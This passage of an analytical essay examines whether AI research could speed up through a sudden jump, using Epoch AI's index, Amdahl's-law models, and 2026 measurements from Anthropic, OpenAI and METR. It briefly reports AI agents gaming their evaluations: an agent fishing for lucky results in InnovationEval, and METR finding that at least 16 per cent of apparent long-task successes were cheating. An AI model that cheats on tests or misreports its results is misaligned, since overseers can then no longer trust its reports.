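(135.8 − 130.0) ÷ 3.0 − 0.2 = 1.7 years

That is a real jump, but GPT-4 is a misleading starting point. It was so far ahead of its rivals when it came out that nobody beat it for a year, which makes the trend after it look slow. Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, though it warns that the oldest data are very uncertain. Epoch's trend for models without reasoning, which runs into early 2025, is 6 points a year.

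The comparison also depends on which model is judged. Christiano thought it fairer to measure AlphaGo's method once it had matured, which would suggest judging the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 with a score of 142.7. The table applies the same calculation to both models, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Lead of o1-preview | Lead of o1 |
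|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Leading models before April 2024 | 8 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

Christiano's estimates of the jump made by the mature version of AlphaGo ranged from five to ten years, and AI Impacts' estimates for AlexNet ranged from three to six. So even the full o1 was probably a smaller jump than either, and the early version of o1 was certainly smaller on any of these trends.

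The figures in the table are imprecise. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, which alone would put the first estimate anywhere between half a year and almost three years. The interval for GPT-4 is wider still. At its upper end, there would have been no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the calculation would divide by roughly zero.

The scores also change between editions. Epoch recalculates the whole scale as it adds models and tests, according to Globaia, which republishes the index. It keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but other scores can move by a few points. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, scored 154.6 in an earlier edition from Epoch AI and 152.6 in the September one. Lowering GPT-4's score by even half a point would reduce the first estimate from 1.7 years to 1.5.

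Another way to estimate o1-preview's lead, without a trend line, is to see when models without reasoning matched its score. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 in October 2024, six weeks after o1-preview, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched o1-preview's score in February 2025. By this measure, o1-preview was about five months ahead of models without reasoning. The developers of these later models may have learned from reasoning models, in which case the true lead was longer.

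The bigger change came afterwards, with the top score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This makes the full o1's lead hard to interpret, because the later a model on the new, steeper trend appears, the further it will be above the old trend. Epoch AI puts the start of the faster progress in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have been its only cause. The commenter who raised the boundary problem had expected new ideas to work more like this, with the first version of a new method often only slightly better than the old method, but progress faster from then on.

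Reasoning models also fit the boundary problem. Many companies were trying to improve language models in 2023 and 2024, but mostly by making them bigger, and fewer seem to have put serious effort into training them to reason. Other companies then caught up quickly, and the full o1 held first place for only a little over three months, which was the longest lead of any model since GPT-4.

An index of general ability can also hide jumps in a single skill. If AI systems suddenly became much better at choosing research questions and at nothing else, their scores on most of Epoch's tests would hardly change. The o1 case is therefore evidence about how much a crowded field can jump as a whole, but one part of the field could jump by more.

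### What a crowded field still allows

The laboratories' attention makes a catch-up jump less likely but not impossible, and any jump that still happens will probably be smaller than the one in Go. The effect is strongest in engineering, where agents already work alongside researchers every day. Researchers there will soon use any method that helps, so years of gains are unlikely to build up unnoticed. In open-ended research, the laboratories clearly want progress, but nobody outside them knows how hard they have tried to train agents for it.

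In 2025, the critic who replied to Byrnes gave about a 10 per cent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a new approach or a sudden advance in algorithms would produce a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress. This estimate covers jumps in AI generally, including ones from methods that don't exist yet, so it isn't the chance of a catch-up jump in AI research. It does give some idea of how seriously someone who expects mostly gradual progress takes the possibility of a large jump.

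The laboratories' attention leaves fewer old gains to collect, but it also makes progress less smooth. When somebody finds a new method, the laboratories assign people and processors to exploit it within months. In a neglected field, the same discovery might take years to have much effect, as convolutional networks did between LeNet and AlexNet.

A jump that covers fewer years of progress can still be a large jump in ability. Before reasoning models, a year of progress was a gain of between 3 and 8 points on Epoch's index. At the recent pace, it is a gain of 14 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

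## How steady progress can produce a sudden gain in usefulness

AI systems can become much more useful within a year or two even if their abilities never jump. Their abilities can improve at a steady rate, through methods every laboratory already uses, while researchers go from delegating almost none of their work to delegating most of it. This requires neither a lagging domain nor an imported method, so a laboratory suddenly getting far more out of AI is, by itself, weak evidence of a catch-up jump.

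### How long research tasks take

Suppose researchers spend half their working time on tasks that take a person less than 16 hours. Suppose too that task lengths are log-normal, meaning they form a bell curve when measured in doublings, with a standard deviation of two doublings. About two thirds of the work then consists of tasks that take 4 to 64 hours. Assume also that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and that its horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months.

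| Months | Time horizon | Share of the work AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 16% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 84% |
| 32 | 256 hours | 98% |

The horizon quadruples from each row to the next. The first quadrupling adds 14 percentage points to AI's share of the work, and the next two add 34 each, because most of the work is in tasks that those two bring within the horizon. A straight-line projection from the first eight months would put AI's share at about 30 per cent at month 16.

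These numbers are invented, and the steepness depends on the standard deviation. If it were four doublings, the share would start at 16 per cent and reach only 84 per cent by month 32. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses a similar S-shaped curve. In Kwa's model, the automated share of AI research rises with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Going from 50 to 73 per cent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the growth rates the model assumes for early 2026, that would take 7 to 20 months, compared with five months in the example. Kwa's range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly three to eight doublings, so the example is relatively steep.

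The assumption of a sharp cut-off matters even more. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They gave 41 language models text-based tasks from across the American labour market. People with experience of each task graded the answers, counting an answer as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Length made little difference. If a model succeeded at half of the tasks of one length, it would succeed at about 43 per cent of tasks ten times as long. On METR's research and software tasks, the same calculation gives about 25 per cent.

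Neither curve is close to a cut-off. The share of work in the example would rise from 23 to 77 per cent over the 32 months with the slope from METR's tasks, and from 42 to 58 per cent with the slope from the labour market tasks. The horizon would double every four months in both cases. Mertens and colleagues warn that when the curve is nearly flat, a tiny improvement in success produces a very short doubling time, so a fast-growing horizon does not show that AI is taking over work quickly.

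They suspect that the two slopes differ because METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, such as finding a bug, while theirs often do not. If so, AI engineering would have a sharper cut-off than open-ended research. But the models they tested had all the information they needed in the prompt and answered in at most 700 words, so the results are a poor guide to projects lasting weeks. METR's trend is limited too, because, as *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out, it comes mainly from software engineering.

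### The work left for people

The share of work that AI can do is not yet a measure of how much faster research goes. If automated tasks cost no time at all, a project takes only as long as the part that people still do:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the automated share of the work. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. At month 16, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 50, so research goes twice as fast. At month 24 it takes 16 hours and the speed-up is about 6. At month 32 it takes a little over 2 hours and the speed-up is about 44. The last eight months add only 14 percentage points to the automated share, but they remove most of the remaining human work.

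The speed-up of 44 would fall to about 23 if people always had to do another 2 per cent of the work themselves. In the formula, s must also be a share of working time. If 16 hours were instead the median length in a list of tasks, half of the working time would be in tasks of more than 109 hours. Every speed-up would then come about 11 months later, although the curve would have the same shape.

Slow experiments and costly checking flatten the curve. Suppose that a person has to check everything the AI system does, and that checking takes a fraction c of the time the task would take by hand:

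speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + cs)

If checking takes a fifth of a project's original time and nobody can shorten it, the speed-up can never exceed 5. The formula gives the same numbers if that fifth is spent waiting for experiments instead.

Computing power can limit research less rigidly. In a note on AI's effect on Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) uses a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Under this estimate, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace with the same computing power.

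The table applies each complication to the example separately. Its last column uses the slope from METR's tasks instead of a sharp cut-off, and assumes that failed attempts use no resources.

| Months | No complications | Checking or waiting takes a fifth of the time | Computing power matters too | Success falls gradually with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
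| 16 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 24 | 6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 44 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 4.3 |

Any one of these complications removes most of the final surge. Research still speeds up several times over, but nothing like 44 times.

Economists call a step that holds back everything else a weak link. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), concern about weak links is largely why economists expect much less growth from AI than people in the industry do. Under Amdahl's law, every task that people still do is a weak link of the strictest kind, because no amount of automated work can make up for it.

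It may be too strict to assume that code can't replace any of a researcher's other work. If coding is half of the work and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding can only double output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024. Unless much of the extra code is padding or barely useful, which Kwa considers possible, people must be using code to replace some of their other work. They might, for example, run five experiments rather than spend a day deciding which one to run.

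Kwa's preferred formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, allows for this. Under it, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI does its share of the work in the example 50 times as fast as people would, the formula gives speed-ups of 1.1, 1.9, 7, 27 and 46. The final figure is close to the one from Amdahl's law, but much more of the gain comes early, and the last eight months add less than a factor of two. Strict bottlenecks make the rise look sudden because they delay the gains from automation until AI is doing nearly everything.

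### When handing over work starts to pay

Usefulness can also rise suddenly within a single type of task. Suppose a task takes a researcher 8 hours by hand, and checking an AI system's answer takes 2. If the answer is wrong, the researcher does the task after all. With a success rate of p, the researcher spends 2 + (1 − p) × 8 hours on average, so handing over the task saves time only if

p > checking time ÷ time by hand

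which is 25 per cent here. That is the usefulness threshold, the level of ability at which handing work to an AI system starts to save more effort than checking and correcting it costs. A system that improves from 10 to 20 per cent has doubled its score without saving anybody any time.

Another change comes when the system is reliable enough that the researcher can stop checking its work. Suppose an uncaught mistake adds 40 hours of work later.

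| Success rate | Average hours with checking | Average hours without checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 | 32 | Do it by hand (8 hours) |
| 50% | 6 | 20 | Check |
| 90% | 2.8 | 4 | Check |
| 95% | 2.4 | 2 | Don't check |
| 99% | 2.1 | 0.4 | Don't check |

Between 90 and 99 per cent, the researcher's time falls from 2.8 hours to 0.4, a seventh of what it was. Most of the saving comes from no longer spending 2 hours checking answers. Better answers could not reduce that time while the researcher still read every one.

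AI would suddenly become more useful across a whole laboratory only if many kinds of work crossed their thresholds together, which they usually won't. Checking whether a program runs faster takes minutes, while checking whether a paper's conclusion is right may take weeks, so AI becomes useful for speeding up programs long before it becomes useful for writing papers. People also misjudge where the threshold is. Kwa recalls a METR trial from early 2025 in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower, partly because they had little experience with the tools. Laboratories may therefore adopt a system before it helps, or keep checking its work after they could have stopped. Either mistake spreads the change over a longer period.

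The most likely exception is a flaw that affects all of an agent's work, such as the fishing for lucky results in InnovationEval. Even if most of such an agent's work is good, researchers can't safely skip checking it. If a developer trained an agent to report its results honestly, researchers could check much less of its work, and it could become more useful for many kinds of work at once.

### Missing parts

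Yudkowsky's example of a car that handles 99 per cent of road situations illustrates a threshold of this kind. If each journey contains 100 situations, the car completes only about 37 per cent of journeys without help, so every journey needs a driver at the wheel. A car that handled 99.99 per cent of situations would complete 99 per cent of journeys. Yudkowsky thought that language models had few uses in 2021 because they were likewise not quite right and not quite complete. Christiano thought it mattered far more that they were still not very intelligent.

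Yudkowsky added that the 99 per cent car could be very useful in new cities built for it, with fences and no other traffic, but he didn't expect governments to allow them. An AI laboratory can rearrange its own work much more freely. For instance, it can give agents only the problems that a computer can score, and so benefit from agents that would fail elsewhere.

A reader of the 2021 debate compared Yudkowsky's view to a steam locomotive with one part missing. People can push the locomotive at perhaps 1 kilometre an hour, but once somebody fits the part, it accelerates to 100. Christiano, in effect, asked when it would travel at 20, and Yudkowsky answered that it would do so only briefly, on its way to 100.

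Another reader replied that the history of steam power supports Christiano. The first steam engines were weak and wasted most of their fuel, and people used them to pump water. Savery, Newcomen and Watt each made engines much more efficient, but it was a long time before an engine could move even its own weight. Yudkowsky's side answered that prototypes are always poor compared with what follows, but how much a prototype can do depends on the technology. The first nuclear bombs were crude by later standards but still had an enormous effect.

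The historical reply is right that inventors rarely arrive at a nearly complete engine design that does nothing. But it doesn't rule out a jump when developers have most of the parts working and lack one. The better objection in that case is that a person can do the missing part's job. If AI did 95 per cent of a research project and people did the rest, Amdahl's law would still allow a 20-fold speed-up.

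People can supply the missing part only if it is separate from the rest. Deciding which project to start is fairly separate, and a person can do it in an afternoon. But a disappointing result that deserves a second look may come at any point in a project, so a person would have to follow all of it to notice. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the logs of two agents. If agents lack this sort of judgement, supplying it would take people a lot of time, and the locomotive analogy fits AI research better than the history of steam suggests.

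### The "sonic boom" argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that slow adoption could also produce a jump. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he observed that companies had to do a lot of tedious work to benefit from the models of the time, such as changing how people worked and building software around the model. He expected a "drop-in remote worker" to make this much easier. This would be an AI system that could join a company like a new employee, use a computer and work on a project for weeks. If it arrived before companies had finished adapting to earlier models, the economic value of AI would rise somewhat discontinuously. He called this a "sonic boom", presumably because a supersonic aircraft outruns its own sound, which then reaches people on the ground all at once.

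For example, a company might need two years to adapt to the models it has now. After one year, a drop-in AI worker comes out that takes only a month to set up. The company gets little from AI for thirteen months and then a great deal, even if the models improved at a constant rate.

Aschenbrenner also argued for something closer to a catch-up jump. He thought developers had "hobbled" their models, for instance by giving them no long-term memory, and that fairly small changes could unlock abilities the models largely already had. GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred words, roughly what a person thinks in a few minutes. If a modest change to its training let it think productively for the equivalent of months, its measured ability would leap along with its usefulness, whereas the sonic boom does not require a leap in measured ability.

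Later reviews of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been fairly favorable. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) found that his forecast about "unhobbling" had held up well, largely because of reasoning models. But agents still mostly failed at using a computer to run errands online, and the reviewer doubted that drop-in workers would arrive by 2027 or 2028, while admitting to past mistakes about such things. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which considers evidence up to May 2026, judges his forecasts about technology and infrastructure to be largely supported. Neither review gives much support to the "sonic boom" prediction, which is about how companies adapt rather than how good the models are.

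The argument is also weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy. A bank may well wait for an AI system that needs no special preparation, but AI laboratories already use each model for whatever it can do, so far fewer gains are left to arrive all at once with a later model.

### Telling a threshold from a catch-up jump

When a system suddenly becomes more useful because it crosses a threshold, its underlying ability stays on the earlier trend, whereas in a catch-up jump its ability rises above that trend. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring ability and usefulness separately.

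AI Impacts' recipe for measuring jumps works on both. In the task-length example, the speed-up rises from 1.02 to 6.3 over the first two years, or 2.64 a year, and then reaches 44 in another eight months:

(44 − 6.3) ÷ 2.64 − 0.67 = 13.6 years

By the group's standards that is a substantial jump, though measuring it against an exponential trend would shrink it to about a year and a half. The time horizon did not jump over the same eight months, because it kept doubling every four months, so the jump in usefulness is a threshold effect. If the horizon had instead gone from 64 hours to 1,000 in those eight months, it would have doubled twice as many times as expected. That would have been a jump of eight months of progress, and an imported method would be one possible explanation.

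A measure of ability must not have its own threshold. An agent that must get 100 steps right in a row to finish a task, and has a 3.2 per cent chance of error at each step, finishes 4 per cent of its tasks. After its error rate halves five times, it finishes 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the share of finished tasks would think ability had jumped, even though the error rate had fallen steadily. Mertens and colleagues note that all-or-nothing scoring may explain some of the sudden leaps that earlier researchers reported in language models. Judging research papers by whether a conference accepts them has the same problem, since a paper that is nearly good enough and a hopeless one both count as rejections.

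The time horizon, like Epoch AI's index, can also hide a jump in a single skill. Observers would then mistake a catch-up jump for steady progress crossing a threshold. To avoid this, they would need a separate record of that skill from before the change.

Old models can help where no such record exists. METR suggests having them try tasks that people now give newer models, to estimate how quickly better models automate work. The same experiment could help show whether a sudden gain in usefulness came from crossing a threshold or from a jump in ability. Suppose researchers suddenly begin to trust a new model to design experiments. If the previous model's designs turn out to be acceptable 85 per cent of the time and the new one's 95 per cent, the new model has probably crossed a threshold. If the previous model almost never produced an acceptable design, and the trend predicted that the new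 one would do little better, ability has jumped.

A catch-up jump can also happen during steady progress, and its effect then depends on when it arrives. Suppose an imported method suddenly quadruples the horizon in the example, which is equivalent to eight months of progress. At the start, this would raise the speed-up under Amdahl's law from 1.02 to 1.2, which researchers might barely notice. At month 16, it would raise the speed-up from 2 to 6. Strong competition between laboratories probably limits catch-up jumps in AI research to small ones, but even a small one could have a large effect if AI were already doing half of the work.

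## What the measurements show so far

The published figures on AI's part in AI research mostly cover less than two years, but the shape of each series still helps distinguish between three possibilities. In a catch-up jump, ability should rise suddenly and then grow at roughly its old pace. If AI research is simply speeding up, ability should start growing faster and not return to its old pace. If agents have crossed a usefulness threshold, researchers should rely on them much more while their ability stays on trend.

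| Measure | Measured by | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | Anthropic | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of research work that Claude leads | Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | Anthropic | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Success on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | OpenAI | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
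| Success on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | OpenAI | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |
| 50 per cent time horizon of a leading model | METR | 214 minutes, August 2025 | About 12 hours, February 2026 |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | METR | 1 (before October 2025) | 1.9 times as fast, October 2026 |

### The work Claude does at Anthropic

Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code merged (accepted) into Anthropic's own software before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Any share that goes from nearly nothing to nearly everything must rise steeply at some point, so the starting and ending values alone can't be used to tell whether there was a sudden jump. The share also depends on engineers' habits as well as Claude's ability, since engineers may have started using Claude for code it could have written months earlier.

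Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent of it, people were still writing 1.6 times as much as before, so an 80 per cent share doesn't mean that Claude took over four fifths of the coding people used to do. Human-written code would have fallen below its 2024 level only if Claude's share was above 87.5 per cent.

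Anthropic's index of research work that Claude leads under human supervision, published in September 2026, rose much faster. In the earlier worked example, where AI's time horizon doubles every four months, its share of the work would grow from 1 per cent to only about 6 per cent in six months. For the share to reach 26 per cent in that time, either the horizon would have to double every seven or eight weeks, or the tasks would have to be much more alike in length than the example assumes.

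This makes the index the best candidate in the table for a sudden gain in usefulness. But the index counts only projects that Claude led, and excludes those where it did most of the work under a person's direction, so many projects may have been just short of counting in February. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may credit Claude with leading more often than a researcher's would.

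Extrapolating the index is hazardous. An S-shaped curve through its two published values passes 50 per cent in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research only by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation at the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

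### Scored tasks and time horizons

Anthropic asks its models to speed up a small training program, which is a cleaner measure of ability because it is scored by running time. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times to 16.5 times in the six months to November 2025, then to 52 times by April 2026. Speed-ups multiply, so an exponential trend suits them better than a straight line. The average doubled every 2.4 months in the first period and every 3.0 months in the second, which left the April result about a month behind the exponential trend. With a straight-line trend, AI Impacts' method would count the second gain as a jump of almost eleven months.

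This is steady, very fast growth on an automatically scored engineering task. But there are only three averages, so a sudden jump could still have happened between two of the dates. The speed-ups also depend on the original program, and would be larger for every model if it was badly written.

METR's time horizons cover a longer period and a wider set of software and research tasks. METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the horizon doubled about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The exponential version of the recipe puts it two or three months ahead of the trend, which is too little to call a jump.

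But the uncertainty is far larger than the lead. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's range for the best public models of early 2026 as 5 to 61 hours. The low end would mean that progress had slowed, and the high end that it had jumped ahead by more than a year. METR also found that at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, so cheating inflates the longest horizons.

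METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it judged that the 50 per cent horizons of the companies' internal models had probably reached that limit by March 2026. If a model's horizon jumped from 16 hours to 100, the chart would show only that it was at least 16. The 80 per cent horizon is still well below the limit, at about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones by METR's estimate. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends, so for now the 80 per cent horizon is a better place to look for a jump.

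### Success on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures agents on real work its researchers give them. An AI classifier reviews the researchers' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes sessions with an uncertain outcome. It reported in September that success rates had generally risen from January to July, but that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

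OpenAI's November report, *The jagged frontier*, covers what agents complete on their own. Between March and October, their success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose by a factor of 2.7 on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the report, adds success rates of 72 per cent for technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which models train.

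With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in ability. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, agents would succeed at 52 per cent overall. If the share of monitoring rose to three quarters, they would succeed at 66 per cent without improving at either kind of task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The overall success rate could also understate improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work.

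Ramez Naam, a technology writer, found OpenAI's September figures much less impressive. On his reading, the 80 per cent time horizon on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that the horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer has to grade them, and that real work is messier.

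Naam's reading seems to conflict with success rates that doubled or more, but the two fit together. Suppose that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task's length doubles, where

log-odds = ln(success rate ÷ failure rate)

The horizons below come from drawing a line through each month's two success rates, assuming that the midpoints of OpenAI's two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

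| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, much as METR's did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. Agents improved on long tasks but did not become much more reliable on short ones. These are rough estimates, particularly for the 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter than the tasks in either group. If success on the longer tasks in October were one percentage point higher or lower, the estimate of the 80 per cent horizon would change from 16 minutes to 13 or 20.

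So Naam is right that agents are still unreliable on real research tasks, and that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of task that researchers can hand over with confidence. But ability can keep growing while the 80 per cent horizon stays flat, and an agent can be useful with a success rate below 80 per cent. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task that takes two hours to check, handing it over saves time on average once the success rate passes 25 per cent. Success on OpenAI's longer tasks passed that level between March and October. Researchers used agents more as success rates rose, and agent running time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October.

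The November report also gives a little evidence about open-ended research. OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. People had supplied all of them for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae says researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

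These are recollections from a few people, who may misremember who thought of what. They suggest that agents are beginning to contribute ideas while working alongside researchers, as we would expect if the agents' judgement were improving gradually.

### What staff say and what trials find

Staff estimates of AI's value vary widely. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, people who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic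 survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months? The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff or, asked separately, 30 per cent of its computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula for the effect of labour and computing power on the pace of research turns these answers into speed-ups:

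- giving up 40 per cent of staff: 1 ÷ 0.6^0.55 = 1.32
- giving up 30 per cent of computing power: 1 ÷ 0.7^0.45 = 1.17

If the researchers judged the trade correctly, agents were making their teams roughly 20 to 30 per cent faster. The trade was hypothetical, and a team might not fully feel the loss of colleagues within three months. Still, people who believed that agents made their whole team 12 times as fast would probably have given very different answers.

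Trials measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions. In the early 2025 METR trial that Kwa recalls, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. AI slowed them down without their realising it. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that they had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster. The tools in the trial are now more than a year and a half old and were mostly used with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. By February 2026, METR had newer data and was writing about how AI speeds developers up. Such trials also become harder to run as the tools improve, because developers who rely on AI may refuse to work without it or withhold the tasks where it helps most.

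Kwa's estimate that coding agents at least double a researcher's output partly addresses this problem because it starts from the amount of merged code. But Kwa assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025. The company's computing power grew over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

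### Whether the models improve faster

All these measures are still indirect indicators of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has set a threshold for that pace, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic claimed a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

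An unpublished version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that a factor above two was described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. "Not yet two" was therefore a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the company thought it was.

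METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

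A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts the models 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.8 years. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump. The trend also doesn't have the shape of a catch-up jump, because it becomes steeper around October 2025 and stays steeper.

The change could still have begun with a jump. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a big research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. If a breakthrough started it, an imported method might have given the models a sudden gain just before AI assistance began to sustain the faster pace. Readers cannot check this possibility because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

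METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and other causes bring the total to 1.9. If only AI's contribution counts, Anthropic's August claim could still have been narrowly true in October, even though the company was making almost two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. The difference between 1.7 and 2 is too small, given the wide uncertainty, to settle whether it has.

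The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warnings that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. That is 17 per cent faster than Epoch's trend of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024, but twice the pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024.

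In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them. It attributed the speedup to reasoning models. AI's growing role in research could explain why a fast pace continued or increased, but it probably did not cause this earlier acceleration.

According to METR, Anthropic's staff said AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. The doubling is therefore evidence that AI can speed up research considerably before it can replace researchers, not that it suddenly became good at open-ended research.

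### Views from inside and outside

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single step, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. METR could also see three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. With these included, the faster pace is hard to dismiss. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a public document about the model, had estimated a speed-up of 1.7, and the newer models raised the figure to 1.9.

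Companies use new models internally before they sell them. Going by METR's estimates of the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, internal models in spring 2026 could do tasks two to nearly three times as long as public ones could. If that length doubles every four months, the internal models were four to six months ahead. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies can also run their models with far more computing power than their customers can.

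Spaced-out releases make this steady progress look like a series of steps. If a company's models improve by 14 points a year and it releases one every six months, outsiders see a seven-point gain at each release. AI Impacts' method gives a jump of zero here, because seven points is the gain expected over six months.

A change in the delay before release is more misleading. Suppose a company normally waits six months after training a model but releases the next one after one month. Outsiders will measure a jump of five extra months of progress, though nothing unusual happened in the laboratory. A longer delay would make progress appear to stall. To avoid the error, outsiders would need to date each model by when its training ended.

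Competition reduces the problem. The leading model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks, and The Decoder reports that the lead now changes more often and by smaller margins. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is less than two points. A large jump in the whole field's publicly visible progress would therefore require several companies to hold back their best models at the same time.

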